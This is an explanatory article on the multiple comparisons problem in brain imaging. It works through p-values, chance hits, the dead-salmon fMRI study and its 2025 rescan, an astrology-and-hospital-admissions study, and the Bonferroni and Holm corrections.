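# Multiple comparisons in high-dimensional data: the dead-salmon study and how chance produces findings

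## Brain scans, significance tests and the arithmetic of many tests

The multiple comparisons problem arises when a researcher runs many tests on the same data. Each test has a small chance of indicating an effect where none exists, so with enough tests some false effects are almost certain to appear, and in the results they look the same as real ones. Statisticians such as John Tukey and Henry Scheffé worked on the problem in the 1950s, when a study might compare a handful of group averages. It became far more pressing once computers could run tens of thousands of tests at once, as they now do in genetics and brain imaging.

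The best-known illustration of the multiple comparisons problem is a brain scan of a dead salmon. Bennett, Baird and colleagues used it in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* to show what chance can produce when nobody corrects for the number of tests. There are now similar worries about the search for meaningful features inside artificial neural networks, although the parallel has limits. The arithmetic is short, but it is easier to follow with some idea of what a scanner records.

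### What the scanner records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Neurons need more energy when they are more active, and nearby blood vessels deliver more oxygenated blood than the tissue uses. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, weakens the scanner's signal once it has given up its oxygen. Fresh blood washes this oxygen-poor haemoglobin out of an active region, so the signal there, called the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, rises slightly.

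The response is slow. Lindquist (2008), in *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data*, writes that it starts about two seconds after the neural activity begins, peaks five to eight seconds after the neural activity peaks, and then dips below the baseline for roughly ten seconds. Analysis software comes with a standard curve of this shape, called the haemodynamic response function. Soares, Magalhães and colleagues (2016), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, describe one that peaks five to six seconds after a stimulus and settles after 25 to 30 seconds.

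A scan divides the measured volume into small boxes of equal size, called voxels, which typically measure about 3 × 3 × 5 millimetres. A grid of 64 × 64 × 30 has 122,880 voxels, and the scanner measures them all in about two seconds. According to Lindquist, an experiment repeats this 100 to 2,000 times per person, often for 10 to 40 people. This produces a noisy time series for every voxel, or roughly 100,000 series per person. Many of these voxels contain only background. Bennett and colleagues put a typical volume at 130,000 voxels, about 60,000 of them in the brain.

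BOLD is an indirect measure of neural activity, and researchers still argue over how well it tracks that activity. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, reported that oxygen consumption had moved in the opposite direction in about 40% of the voxels with significant BOLD changes. A reanalysis of their data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, found that estimates of oxygen consumption varied so much between participants that 77.2% of the voxels could not be reliably classified either way. The multiple comparisons problem arises before researchers can interpret a BOLD change, when they test whether the signal changed at all.

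### One regression per voxel

Suppose a volunteer looks at photographs for 20 seconds, rests for 20 seconds, and repeats this for several minutes. The analyst wants to find the voxels whose signal rises and falls with the photographs. To model the signal such a voxel should produce, the analyst starts with a line that equals 1 while photographs are on the screen and 0 during rest. The blood response does not switch on and off instantly, so the analyst convolves the line with the haemodynamic response function, which means replacing every instant of stimulation with a small copy of the response curve and adding the copies up. The result is a delayed, rounded wave, x(t).

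A general linear model then fits this wave to the measured signal Y(t) of one voxel:

Y(t) = β₀ + β₁ · x(t) + nuisance terms + noise

Here β₀ is the signal at rest and β₁ is how much the signal rises when the photographs are shown. The nuisance terms account for disturbances such as slow drift, which *Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis* (2010) traces to the volunteer's physiology and to the scanner. The fit gives an estimate of β₁ and a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from scan to scan because of noise. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the test statistic, t, so a t of 4 means that the estimated response is four times its standard error.

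Software repeats this fit for each voxel separately, ignoring its neighbours, so the approach is usually called "massively univariate". It is a short cut, since a full model of the signal across space and time together is, as Lindquist notes, generally not considered feasible. *Data-driven techniques for translational neuroscience and personalized neuro-health* (2026) still describes this approach as the dominant framework for classical fMRI analysis. The coloured patches on published brain pictures usually mark the voxels whose statistic passed some cutoff. For instance, *Portfolio Decisions and Brain Reactions via the CEAD method* (2020) tested whether the coefficient was zero at each voxel and accepted voxels with a score above 3.09 if at least 20 of them lay together. The cutoff itself was not adjusted for the number of voxels.

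The effects of a stimulus on the fMRI signal are faint. *Randomized Wavelets on Arbitrary Domains and Applications to Functional MRI Analysis* (2013) plots an average over 577 voxels to make the link between stimulus and signal visible in one well-known dataset. Nobody can pick out a responding voxel by eye, so researchers rely almost entirely on the significance test to find one.

### What a p-value is

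A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. For a single voxel, the null hypothesis is that β₁ is zero. The p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value is correct only if every assumption behind its calculation holds, apart from the null hypothesis being tested. These include assumptions about the researcher's conduct, such as that nobody chose to present this p-value because it was small. A researcher who searches 100,000 voxels and displays those with the smallest p-values violates that assumption, however well the regression fits.

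Researchers fix a threshold α (alpha) in advance and call a result significant if its p-value is at or below it. The usual choice is 0.05. Brain imagers often use 0.001, which corresponds to a z-score of about 3.09 in a one-sided test. A false positive, or chance hit, is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. If the test's assumptions hold, this happens at a rate of α. A false negative is a nonsignificant result when the effect is real. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size, so the false negative rate is one minus the power. Lowering α reduces chance hits but, with the same data, also reduces power. Power is usually modest, and even if two independent studies of a real effect each have 80% power, the probability that both reach significance is only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

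A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, though this is the most common misreading. The two probabilities can differ greatly. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 voxels really respond, and each voxel is tested at 0.05 with 80% power. About 8 of the 10 will pass, and so will about 50 of the 990 that don't respond (0.05 × 990 = 49.5). About 86% of the voxels that pass at 0.05 are therefore false positives.

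A small p-value does not guarantee that a result will replicate. If the null hypothesis is true and a study gives p = 0.03, the next study has a 3% chance of giving a p-value that low or lower. A large p-value does not show that an effect is absent, since a small study can easily miss a large effect.

Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings of these concepts in every group, including statisticians. In one of those studies, participants judged six false statements about a significant result. Among the methodology instructors, 80.0% believed at least one of the statements, as did 89.7% of the research psychologists and all of the psychology students.

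### Counting chance hits

A family of tests is the set of tests across which a researcher wants to control errors. In a brain scan, the natural family is the tests on all the voxels in one comparison, such as viewing photographs versus resting. The choice is partly a matter of judgement, because a study that makes five such comparisons runs five times as many tests, and a researcher could treat them all as one family.

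Let the family contain m tests and suppose that every null hypothesis is true. For each test, write down a 1 if it passes the threshold and a 0 if it does not. The average of that number over many repetitions is α, because it equals 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise. The count of chance hits is the sum of these m numbers, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

expected number of chance hits = m × α

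If only some of the null hypotheses are true, m counts those alone.

The probability of at least one chance hit takes a further assumption, that the tests are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the others. A single test stays clear of a chance hit with probability 1 − α. All m of them stay clear with probability (1 − α)^m. Therefore

probability of at least one chance hit = 1 − (1 − α)^m

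With 14 tests at the 0.05 level, the probability that none passes is 0.95^14, or about 0.49, so the probability of at least one chance hit is about 0.51. With 13 tests it is 0.49, so 14 is the smallest number of tests that makes a chance hit more likely than not. The average number of chance hits in 14 tests is 0.7, which is higher than 0.51 because some sets of 14 tests contain two or more hits, and the average includes every one of them.

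In a volume of 130,000 voxels, a threshold of 0.05 gives 6,500 expected chance hits. A threshold of 0.001 gives 130, which is still enough to show up as coloured spots on a brain image. Testing only the 60,000 voxels in the brain itself reduces these numbers to 3,000 at 0.05 and 60 at 0.001. If all 130,000 tests are independent, the probability of at least one chance hit at 0.001 differs from 1 only in the 57th decimal place.

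Voxels are not independent. Blood flow spreads across neighbouring voxels, and analysts commonly blur the images before testing, which makes neighbours more strongly correlated. The expected number of chance hits is still m × α, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are related. The formula for the probability of at least one chance hit, however, does require independence. If the 14 tests were perfect copies of one another, they would pass or fail together, and that probability would be 0.05, the same as for a single test. If no two of them could ever pass in the same dataset, it would be 0.70. The expected number is 0.7 in both cases.

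A simplified brain shows how correlation between voxels affects a scan. Suppose the 130,000 voxels form 1,300 blocks of 100, with identical signals within each block and independent signals between blocks. At a threshold of 0.001, the expected number of chance hits is still 130 voxels. But about 27% of scans contain none, and the other 73% contain about 180 on average, always in solid blocks of 100. Real correlation is less than perfect and fades with distance, but it has a similar effect, so chance hits tend to appear in compact patches, much as real activity would.

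### How strong the best noise result looks

A researcher who searches widely will naturally look hardest at the strongest result, so it helps to know how large that result becomes when there is nothing to find. Let each of the m statistics follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which the t statistic of a long scan closely resembles. Call the largest of them M. For any positive number s, the quantity e^(sM) is one of the m quantities e^(sZ), where Z runs through the statistics, so it cannot exceed their sum. Each of these has the average e^(s²/2), which puts the average of e^(sM) at no more than m × e^(s²/2). The exponential function curves upwards, and for such a function the value at the average never exceeds the average of the values. Hence e raised to s times the average of M is also at most m × e^(s²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing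 by s gives

average of M ≤ (ln m)/s + s/2

The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 ln m), where it equals √(2 ln m). This upper bound holds whatever the correlation between the tests. When the tests are independent, the average slowly approaches the bound as m grows, so it grows roughly as √(2 ln m).

The table sets the ceiling beside the value that the largest of m independent noise statistics exceeds half the time.

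| Tests (m) | Expected hits at 0.05 | Expected hits at 0.001 | Probability of at least one hit at 0.05 | √(2 ln m) | Median of the largest statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.7 | 0.014 | 0.51 | 2.30 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.994 | 3.03 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 | above 0.999 | 3.72 | 3.20 |
| 130,000 | 6,500 | 130 | above 0.999 | 4.85 | 4.40 |

A statistic of 4.40 has a one-sided p-value of about five in a million, which would be strong evidence of a real effect if it came from a single planned test. But it is a typical value for the largest statistic among 130,000 independent tests on pure noise. When the tests are correlated, the largest statistic tends to be smaller. With the 1,300 blocks described above, its median is about 3.3, which is still above a cutoff of 3.09.

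The best noise result grows slowly as the number of tests increases. Going from 1,000 tests to 130,000 raises it by only 1.2. A strong real effect can therefore stand out even in a very large search, provided the cutoff accounts for the number of tests.

### Star signs and hospital admissions

The same problem arises outside brain imaging. In ISIS-2, a trial of more than 17,000 heart attack patients, aspirin reduced deaths. But when the investigators split the patients by star sign, aspirin appeared to raise mortality among those born under Gemini or Libra. They meant this result as a joke about careless subgroup analysis. Austin, Mamdani and colleagues (2006) expanded the joke into a full study, *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations*.

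Researchers randomly divided all 10,674,945 residents of Ontario who were between 18 and 100 years old in 2000 into two halves, one to search for links between star signs and illness and the other to check them. In the first half, they worked through the diagnoses behind urgent and emergency hospital admissions, starting with the most common. For each diagnosis, they picked the star sign with the highest admission rate in the year after the person's birthday and tested it against the other eleven combined, at a threshold of 0.05. They continued until every sign had at least two significant diagnoses.

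This took 223 diagnoses, of which 72 (32.3%) gave a significant result. Taurus had ten of these and Scorpio only two. The smallest p-value was 0.0003. Some of the effects also looked large. Scorpios, for example, had an 80% higher probability of admission for lymphoid leukaemia than everyone else.

The share of significant diagnoses was 32% rather than 5% because each test used the sign with the highest rate out of twelve. A two-sided test at 0.05 leaves 2.5% for results that are too high. If star signs make no difference and the twelve comparisons are treated as independent, the probability that at least one sign lands in that 2.5% is 1 − 0.975^12, or about 26%. Chance alone would then make about 58 of the 223 diagnoses significant, slightly fewer than the 72 observed. The comparisons are not quite independent, and a few small differences could be real because star sign also reflects season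 of birth, but the procedure would produce most of the 72 results even if no real differences existed.

Austin and colleagues then tested two diagnoses for each sign, 24 pairs in all, on the second half of the population. These held-out data had played no part in the search. Twenty-two of the 24 associations failed to replicate. In the other two, people born under Leo had a 15% higher probability of admission for gastrointestinal haemorrhage than other residents (p just below 0.05), and those born under Sagittarius had a 38% higher probability of admission for fractures of the humerus, the upper arm bone (p about 0.012).

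The two associations that held up in the fresh data are not good evidence for astrology, because the 24 checks were themselves a family of tests. With no real effects, the expected number of chance hits among them is 1.2. If the checks are independent, the probability of at least one chance hit is 71%, and the probability of two or more is about one in three. Once Austin and colleagues tightened the threshold to allow for 24 tests, neither association passed. Using fresh data removed the bias from selecting associations in the original search, but the checks could still produce new chance hits.

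The error is easy to spot because star signs are an absurd explanation, so the example makes readers seem better at catching such errors than they are. Austin and colleagues point out that if the groups had been clinical, people could probably have made up a plausible mechanism for many of the associations afterwards. Medical trials provide many opportunities for this error. In 131 randomised trials published by four leading medical journals in the first half of 2004, the median number of significance tests on benefits and harms was 19. At a threshold of 0.05, 19 independent tests of a treatment that does nothing yield at least one significant result 62% of the time.

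A finding in a plausible subgroup can fail in the same way, even with a small p-value. A trial of the drug amlodipine in heart failure found no benefit overall. But the drug seemed to prevent deaths (p < 0.001) in patients whose disease did not come from blocked arteries, a subgroup the investigators had specified beforehand. A second trial, designed to test that finding, found no effect on mortality or cardiac events.

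## The dead-salmon experiment

It took a second trial to show that the amlodipine result was probably due to chance. Brain scans of living people pose the same difficulty, because any coloured patch might reflect real activity. In a dead subject, neurons do not fire and blood does not flow, so every voxel that appears to respond to a stimulus is a false positive. In 2005 a graduate student at Dartmouth College performed a psychology experiment on a dead salmon in a scanner, then set the data aside for about three years.

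### From a rehearsal to an Ig Nobel Prize

The student was Craig Bennett, who worked under the psychologist Abigail Baird. They planned to study how people respond to social situations but first had to test the scanner. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, the usual test object is a balloon of mineral oil, but the group wanted stronger contrast and several kinds of tissue. They tried a pumpkin, then a Cornish game hen, and then a whole salmon, which has fat, bone and muscle. In an interview that KALW (2012) carried, Bennett recalled buying the salmon at a supermarket at 6:30 in the morning for $27.50.

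The scan was also the final rehearsal before human volunteers arrived. The team therefore treated the fish as they would a person and gave it instructions, as Bennett explained in the comments under Language Log's *Localization of emotion perception in the brain of fish* (2009). They kept it in the snow outside the imaging centre for ten hours and ate it that night.

Nobody looked for activity in the data until early 2008, when George Wolford, Bennett's co-adviser, was preparing a talk on the multiple comparisons problem and Bennett suggested running the salmon data through the standard analysis. In a blog post quoted by Stanford Law School, Bennett wrote that he had expected some false positives, as in any volume of 65,000 voxels. He was astonished that three of them were side by side along the midline of the salmon's brain.

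Bennett later moved to the University of California, Santa Barbara, where Michael Miller joined as the fourth author. They submitted a poster to the Human Brain Mapping conference in San Francisco in June 2009. Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that almost everyone in the review process took it for a prank. The conference accepted the poster anyway, and that September it spread through blogs, including Neuroskeptic's *fMRI Gets Slap in the Face with a Dead Fish* (2009).

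The group had a harder time finding a journal. They had submitted a paper to *Human Brain Mapping*, according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*, but it came out in 2010 in the first issue of the *Journal of Serendipitous and Unexpected Results*. In 2012 the four authors won the Ig Nobel Prize in neuroscience, awarded for research that makes people laugh and then think. By then readers had downloaded the paper 25,000 times, according to Moley's *Psychology Professor Wolford wins quirky 'Ig Nobel Prize'* (2012).

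### The fish and its task

The salmon was about 18 inches long and weighed 3.8 pounds. Bennett and colleagues packed foam around it to limit its movement. A projector showed photographs of people on a screen, and a mirror above the fish's head reflected them towards its eyes. One photograph showed a girl triumphant after a somersault, and another showed a waiter who had just dropped a plate. The task was to judge which emotion the person in each photograph felt.

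The scanner recorded 140 volumes, one every 2.5 seconds, in slices 4 mm thick. The analysts aligned the volumes with one another, smoothed them with an 8 mm filter, and fitted the usual regression to each voxel, with terms for slow drift. The contrast compared photographs with rest, not one emotion with another. Even in a living subject, a significant voxel would therefore have indicated only that something about the photograph periods, such as light falling on the eye, raised the signal.

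The poster and the paper differ on what the fish was shown.

| | Poster (2009) | Paper (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 15 | 48 |
| One block | one photograph for 10 seconds | four photographs for 2.5 seconds each |
| Rest after each block | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Number of blocks | 15 | 12 |
| Time the blocks fill | 5.5 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Stated scan time | 5.5 minutes | 5.8 minutes |

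The 140 volumes, at 2.5 seconds each, take 350 seconds, or 5.8 minutes. That matches the scan time in the paper, but the paper's twelve blocks leave 86 seconds unaccounted for. The poster's fifteen blocks fill its stated scan time exactly, but that time is 20 seconds too short for 140 volumes. The paper and the poster give the same cutoff, cluster size and cluster p-value, so they almost certainly describe the same scan, and at least one description of the task contains a mistake. The mistake does little harm to the demonstration, because a dead fish responds to neither schedule and a regression on the wrong timings would still test a true null hypothesis.

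### Sixteen voxels out of 8,064

Bennett and colleagues first used an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, which in this model meant a t-value above 3.15, and kept only groups of at least three adjoining voxels. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels in the search volume passed. A cluster of 81 cubic millimetres lay in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the upper spinal column. The image was too coarse to show which part of the brain was involved.

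They then ran the same contrast with two standard corrections, each with a limit of 0.05. One controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of chance hits among the significant results. The other controlled the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of even one chance hit. No voxels were significant under either correction, even when they relaxed both limits to 0.25. If the method is accurate, a family-wise limit of 0.25 yields at least one significant voxel in a quarter of all scans of pure noise, so the salmon's strongest voxel was not unusual for noise.

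The uncorrected count is more surprising, because at a threshold of 0.001 chance should produce about eight hits among 8,064 voxels, and the scan had 16. The three-voxel minimum widens the gap, since it can only remove hits. If the voxels were independent, chance would produce 16 or more hits in fewer than 1% of scans. Taken at face value, that is modest evidence that the salmon was responding to the photographs. The salmon was dead, so either this scan was unlucky or the calculation rests on a false assumption, and two of its assumptions are doubtful.

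#### Smoothing and clumps

The calculation treats voxels as independent, which smoothing rules out. Smoothing replaces the value in each voxel with a weighted average of the values around it. Analysts do this to suppress fine-grained noise. With an 8 mm filter of the kind used here, the weight falls to half at 4 mm from the centre. Neighbouring voxels therefore average over much of the same tissue, and a random upswing in one is largely the same upswing in the next. If the noise is independent from point to point before smoothing, two smoothed values d millimetres apart have

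correlation = 2^(−d²/32)

This is 0.82 at 3 mm, 0.25 at 8 mm and 0.04 at 12 mm. When one voxel passes the 0.001 threshold by chance, a voxel 3 mm away also passes about 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% if the two were independent.

When hits occur in groups, the average number of hits stays the same but single scans vary more, as in the simplified brain made of identical blocks. If the salmon's 8,064 voxels came in 1,008 blocks of eight, about 27% of scans would contain two or more significant blocks, or at least 16 significant voxels, so 16 hits would be an ordinary result.

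Smoothing also weakens the three-voxel minimum, which analysts use because they tend to read isolated voxels as noise and groups as activity. A ball 8 mm across has a volume of 268 cubic millimetres, more than three times that of the cluster in the salmon's brain. Smoothed noise can easily form a patch as large as that cluster.

Bennett and colleagues added a second analysis to the poster, meant to show how false positives are distributed in space. They calculated how much each voxel's signal varied over the 140 volumes and found that the most variable voxels clustered near bright parts of the image. The correlation between a voxel's average brightness and its variability was 0.54. This analysis shows where the noise is strong, but false positives may occur elsewhere. The t statistic already divides by an estimate of each voxel's own noise, so greater noise alone does not make a voxel more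 likely to pass the significance threshold.

#### Noise that carries over from one volume to the next

The other doubtful assumption is that the noise in the 140 volumes is independent from one volume to the next. In practice, a reading that is too high tends to be followed by another that is too high, which is called autocorrelation. The data then contain less independent information than the regression assumes, which makes the standard error too small and t too large. Bennett and colleagues removed slow drift but reported that they did not correct for autocorrelation.

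Very little of it would be enough to matter. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise in one volume and the next, and suppose that it fades to ρ² two volumes apart, ρ³ three apart, and so on. Both versions of the task repeat every 22 seconds. For a regular wave with that period, measured every 2.5 seconds, the spread of t under the null hypothesis is wider than the formula assumes by a factor of about

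√[(1 − ρ²) / (1 − 2ρ cos ω + ρ²)], where ω = 2π × 2.5/22

If ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1.07. A cutoff of 3.15 then works like a cutoff of 2.93, the real rate of chance hits is about 0.002 instead of 0.001, and the expected number in the salmon rises from eight to 16. An autocorrelation this small could therefore account for the entire excess, but Bennett and colleagues did not report the autocorrelation in their data, so this is only a possible explanation.

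Some of the salmon's apparent activity may have come from faulty p-values, which are a separate problem from running too many tests. Correcting for the number of tests does not fix a faulty p-value, although in this case it removed every significant result anyway. Bennett and colleagues listed autocorrelation as a separate problem that needs its own remedy.

#### The cluster's own p-value

Bennett and colleagues also reported a "cluster-level significance" of p = 0.001 for the cluster in the brain cavity. A cluster-level p-value is the probability that noise alone would produce a cluster at least that large. An analyst can calculate it for one cluster by itself or adjust it for all the places where a cluster could have appeared. They did not specify which they had done. If the figure is unadjusted, it is another uncorrected p-value and is unsurprising. If it is adjusted, the cluster survived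 a correction based on size, and the finding that nothing survived correction holds only for tests of individual voxels.

The size of the cluster is puzzling too. If it consisted of the three voxels in Bennett's blog post, each voxel had a volume of 27 cubic millimetres, the same as a 3 mm cube. But then a smaller cluster in the spine could not have met the three-voxel minimum, and the two clusters together would contain far fewer than 16 voxels. The blog post may describe an earlier analysis with different settings. The voxel size would help settle this, but Bennett and colleagues gave only the slice thickness and the field of view.

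The published numbers are too imprecise for anyone to reconstruct exactly what happened in the scan. This doesn't suggest that the dead salmon felt emotions, and the numbers are still good enough for a demonstration.

### What one fish can show

After the poster spread online, one reader asked why the researchers had used only one salmon. One was enough for their main point. The claim at issue was that an uncorrected threshold with a small minimum cluster size protects against false activations, and a single false activation in a subject that cannot have any is a counterexample. The activation's location in the brain made the counterexample vivid. A cluster in the muscle would have been just as false, but the poster would probably have been less interesting and might never have reached a conference.

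Estimating how often the procedure fails requires many scans with no real effect in them. For this, Bennett and colleagues cited a simulation by Edward Vul and colleagues in which a threshold of 0.005 with a ten-voxel minimum produced significant clusters in random noise almost every time. Even an exact failure rate for noise would not reveal what share of published findings are false, because that share also depends on how often researchers look for effects that exist and how much power they have to detect them, neither of which can be estimated from the salmon scan.

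The experiment also didn't test quite the same rule that the paper condemned. Bennett and colleagues objected to the habit of combining p < 0.001 with a minimum cluster size of about eight voxels, but their salmon analysis used a minimum of three, which they justified by the small size of a salmon's brain. If the brain cluster really had three voxels, the eight-voxel rule would have removed it. Their better argument, which doesn't depend on the salmon, is that researchers were using the same fixed cutoffs in searches of 15,000 voxels and of 45,000. At 0.001, those searches produce 15 and 45 chance hits on average, so one cutoff cannot give the same protection in both.

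A dead salmon does not breathe, has no pulse and keeps its head still, so it lacks several sources of noise that can produce false activations in people. It also has no real brain activity for a correction to miss, so a rule that declared every voxel nonsignificant, whatever the data, would have passed the test. The experiment is therefore a good argument for making some correction, but it cannot help anyone decide how strict that correction should be.

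### The second salmon

In 2009 Language Log directed readers to Bennett's website for the raw data, but sixteen years later the data were gone. For *Go Figure* (2025), Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues asked Bennett's team for the data. The team could not find them, so Taylor and colleagues scanned another dead salmon.

They used the same species but changed almost everything else. The new scanner had a field of 3 tesla, twice the strength of the first. They put the fish in a container of Fluorinert, a liquid that removed air pockets, and used gauze to keep it from shaking with the machine. They replaced the photographs of people with a flashing checkerboard, a standard visual stimulus, shown for ten seconds at a time in 20 trials. The two runs had 170 volumes each, and the voxels measured 2 × 2 × 2.5 mm. They also used different analysis software, and published the raw data and code.

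As before, clusters appeared on the uncorrected map and none remained after a family-wise correction. Taylor and colleagues noted that one patch low in the image would have survived the correction if it had been slightly larger.

The second fish mainly shows that the first result did not depend on one scanner, one program or one set of files that nobody can now inspect. It is much weaker evidence about whether the corrections are accurate. A correction that works correctly at the 0.05 level leaves an empty map in 95% of noise scans. A badly faulty one that produced false clusters in 30% of noise scans would still leave both salmon maps empty about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). To tell the two apart, researchers need hundreds of scans without a real effect, or a simulation that imitates them well.

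### How the study came to stand for its opposite

In September 2009, a few bloggers misread the result and concluded that the fish was still thinking, or that the scan had captured its soul, as Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* reported with some amusement. Bennett was more worried that journalists would misinterpret the result and damage the work of good scientists, so he answered comments on Language Log the day the poster reached it. He told Live Science that the poster was addressed to the minority of researchers who still reported uncorrected statistics.

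His worry was reasonable. That year, Discover's *Can a Dead Fish Prove that Modern Brain Studies Are Bunk?* described the study as highlighting a false-positive rate "inherent in fMRI studies". The rate is inherent in uncorrected testing, and the same scan showed no significant activity after correction. The Ig Nobel citation, printed in Scientific American's *announcing the 2012 ignobel prizes* (2012), praised the four researchers for showing that brain researchers "can see meaningful brain activity anywhere". It blamed "simple statistics" but did not mention that better statistics had solved the problem. Press summaries went further. Live Science's *Dead Fish, Exploding Bowels Win Spoof Nobel Prizes* said the study had simply demonstrated how susceptible brain scans are to false signals.

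According to Taylor and colleagues, people outside brain imaging still cite the salmon as proof that fMRI is unreliable, and researchers in the field often misquote it too, although Bennett and colleagues state the need for correction in the paper's title and throughout its text. Taylor and colleagues blame the misreading on the paper's only figure, which shows the salmon with two bright clusters before correction. Bennett and colleagues reported the corrected result only in words, without an image of the same fish with no colour on it, so readers who remember only the figure remember the uncorrected result.

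This account is plausible but probably incomplete. The joke is funnier without the correction, and the prize citation left the correction out even though it did not rely on the figure. But the omission was easy to avoid. Taylor and colleagues redrew the original image with a blank fish beside the coloured one, which makes the effect of the correction hard to miss.

For their own salmon, they went further and also showed the voxels below the threshold, making them fainter where the statistic was weaker. The whole image is mottled, inside the fish and outside it, in a pattern unrelated to anatomy. They also coloured the voxels by the estimated size of the signal change, which was tiny even where the t statistic was fairly high. A chance cluster can survive a correction, as theirs nearly did, but a reader who saw it against that background would have good reason to doubt it.

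## Methods that limit the chance of any false positive

A family-wise correction left both dead salmon without a single significant voxel. Corrections of this kind limit the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one chance hit. If V is the number of chance hits in a family of tests,

FWER = P(V ≥ 1)

If a researcher holds the FWER to 0.05 and repeats the whole study many times, at least 95% of the repetitions will contain no false positives, whether the family has ten tests or 100,000. The FWER does not depend on how many false positives the remaining repetitions contain, so a map with one false voxel counts the same as a map with a thousand.

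Researchers want to limit the chance of any false positive when each significant result must be reliable on its own. If a paper claims that one small brain region responds to faces and that result is due to chance, the claim is wrong even if the results for other voxels are correct. This guarantee is less useful to someone screening thousands of candidates for a follow-up experiment, who can tolerate a few false positives and may prefer to limit the false discovery rate instead.

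A method has weak control of the FWER if the limit holds only when every null hypothesis is true, and strong control if it holds for any mixture of true and false ones. Consider a rule that runs one test on the whole brain and marks every voxel as active if the result is significant at 0.05. In dead salmon, where every null hypothesis is true, it would produce false positives only 5% of the time. In a living person with one strongly responsive region, it would usually mark the entire brain as active. Scans of dead salmon would not reveal this flaw. Claims about particular voxels need strong control, which all the methods below provide when their assumptions hold.

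### Bonferroni and the union bound

The simplest method, named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, divides the permitted error equally among the tests. To keep the FWER at or below α, the researcher tests each of the m hypotheses at significance level α/m.

The proof uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. Adding the probabilities counts any overlap between the events more than once, so the sum can be too large but never too small. Let m₀ be the number of true null hypotheses. Each of them produces a chance hit with probability α/m, so

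FWER ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

The correction is valid however the tests are correlated, because this argument does not involve multiplying probabilities together, which would require independence. Introductions to brain imaging sometimes get this wrong. *Thresholding with Random Field Theory*, a 1999 MRC CBU tutorial by Matthew Brett, lists independence as an assumption of the correction. Independence actually affects how close the error rate comes to its limit. With 8,064 independent tests and a limit of 0.05, the actual rate is 0.0488, so the correction is barely stricter than it needs to be. If the 8,064 tests were identical, the rate would be 0.05/8,064.

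The Bonferroni threshold for the salmon's 8,064 voxels is 0.05 / 8,064, or about 0.0000062, which is 161 times stricter than the 0.001 that produced the coloured patches. In the salmon regression, it raises the cutoff for t from 3.15 to about 4.5 and lowers the expected number of chance hits from eight to 0.05. An analyst can reach the same decisions by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests and comparing the result with 0.05. A voxel with p = 0.0001, which would look impressive in a single test, then has a corrected p-value of 0.81.

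Bonferroni requires each p-value to be accurate far out in the tail of the distribution. The slight autocorrelation that could explain the salmon's excess hits at a threshold of 0.001 would nearly quadruple the rate of chance hits at a threshold of 6 in a million, which could raise the FWER from 5% to about 19%.

The shares of α need not be equal, provided the researcher fixes them before looking at the data. Someone who expects a response in one region of 100 voxels could assign half of the 0.05 to that region, testing its voxels at 0.00025 each and the other 7,964 at about 0.000003. Alternatively, the researcher could test only those 100 voxels, each at 0.0005, which imagers call a small volume correction. Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues (2008), in *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study*, insist that researchers choose the region independently of the test they are correcting. Otherwise,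 a researcher could search the whole brain, draw a region around the best result and correct for only 100 tests.

### Holm's step-down procedure

Bonferroni keeps charging for all m tests even after some of them have turned out to be significant. The Swedish statistician Sture Holm published an improvement in 1979:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger than that, stop and declare nothing significant.
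3. Otherwise, reject its null hypothesis, meaning declare the test significant, and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1).
4. Continue with α/(m − 2), α/(m − 3) and so on. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its cutoff, and declare neither it nor any larger one significant.

The table applies both methods to ten p-values with α = 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Outcome |
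|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | Significant under both |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | Significant under Holm only |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | Not significant; Holm stops |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | Not significant |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | Not significant |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | Not significant |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | Not significant |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | Not significant |
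| 9 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | Not significant |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | Not significant |

Bonferroni rejects one null hypothesis and Holm rejects two. Without any correction, six of the ten would pass at 0.05.

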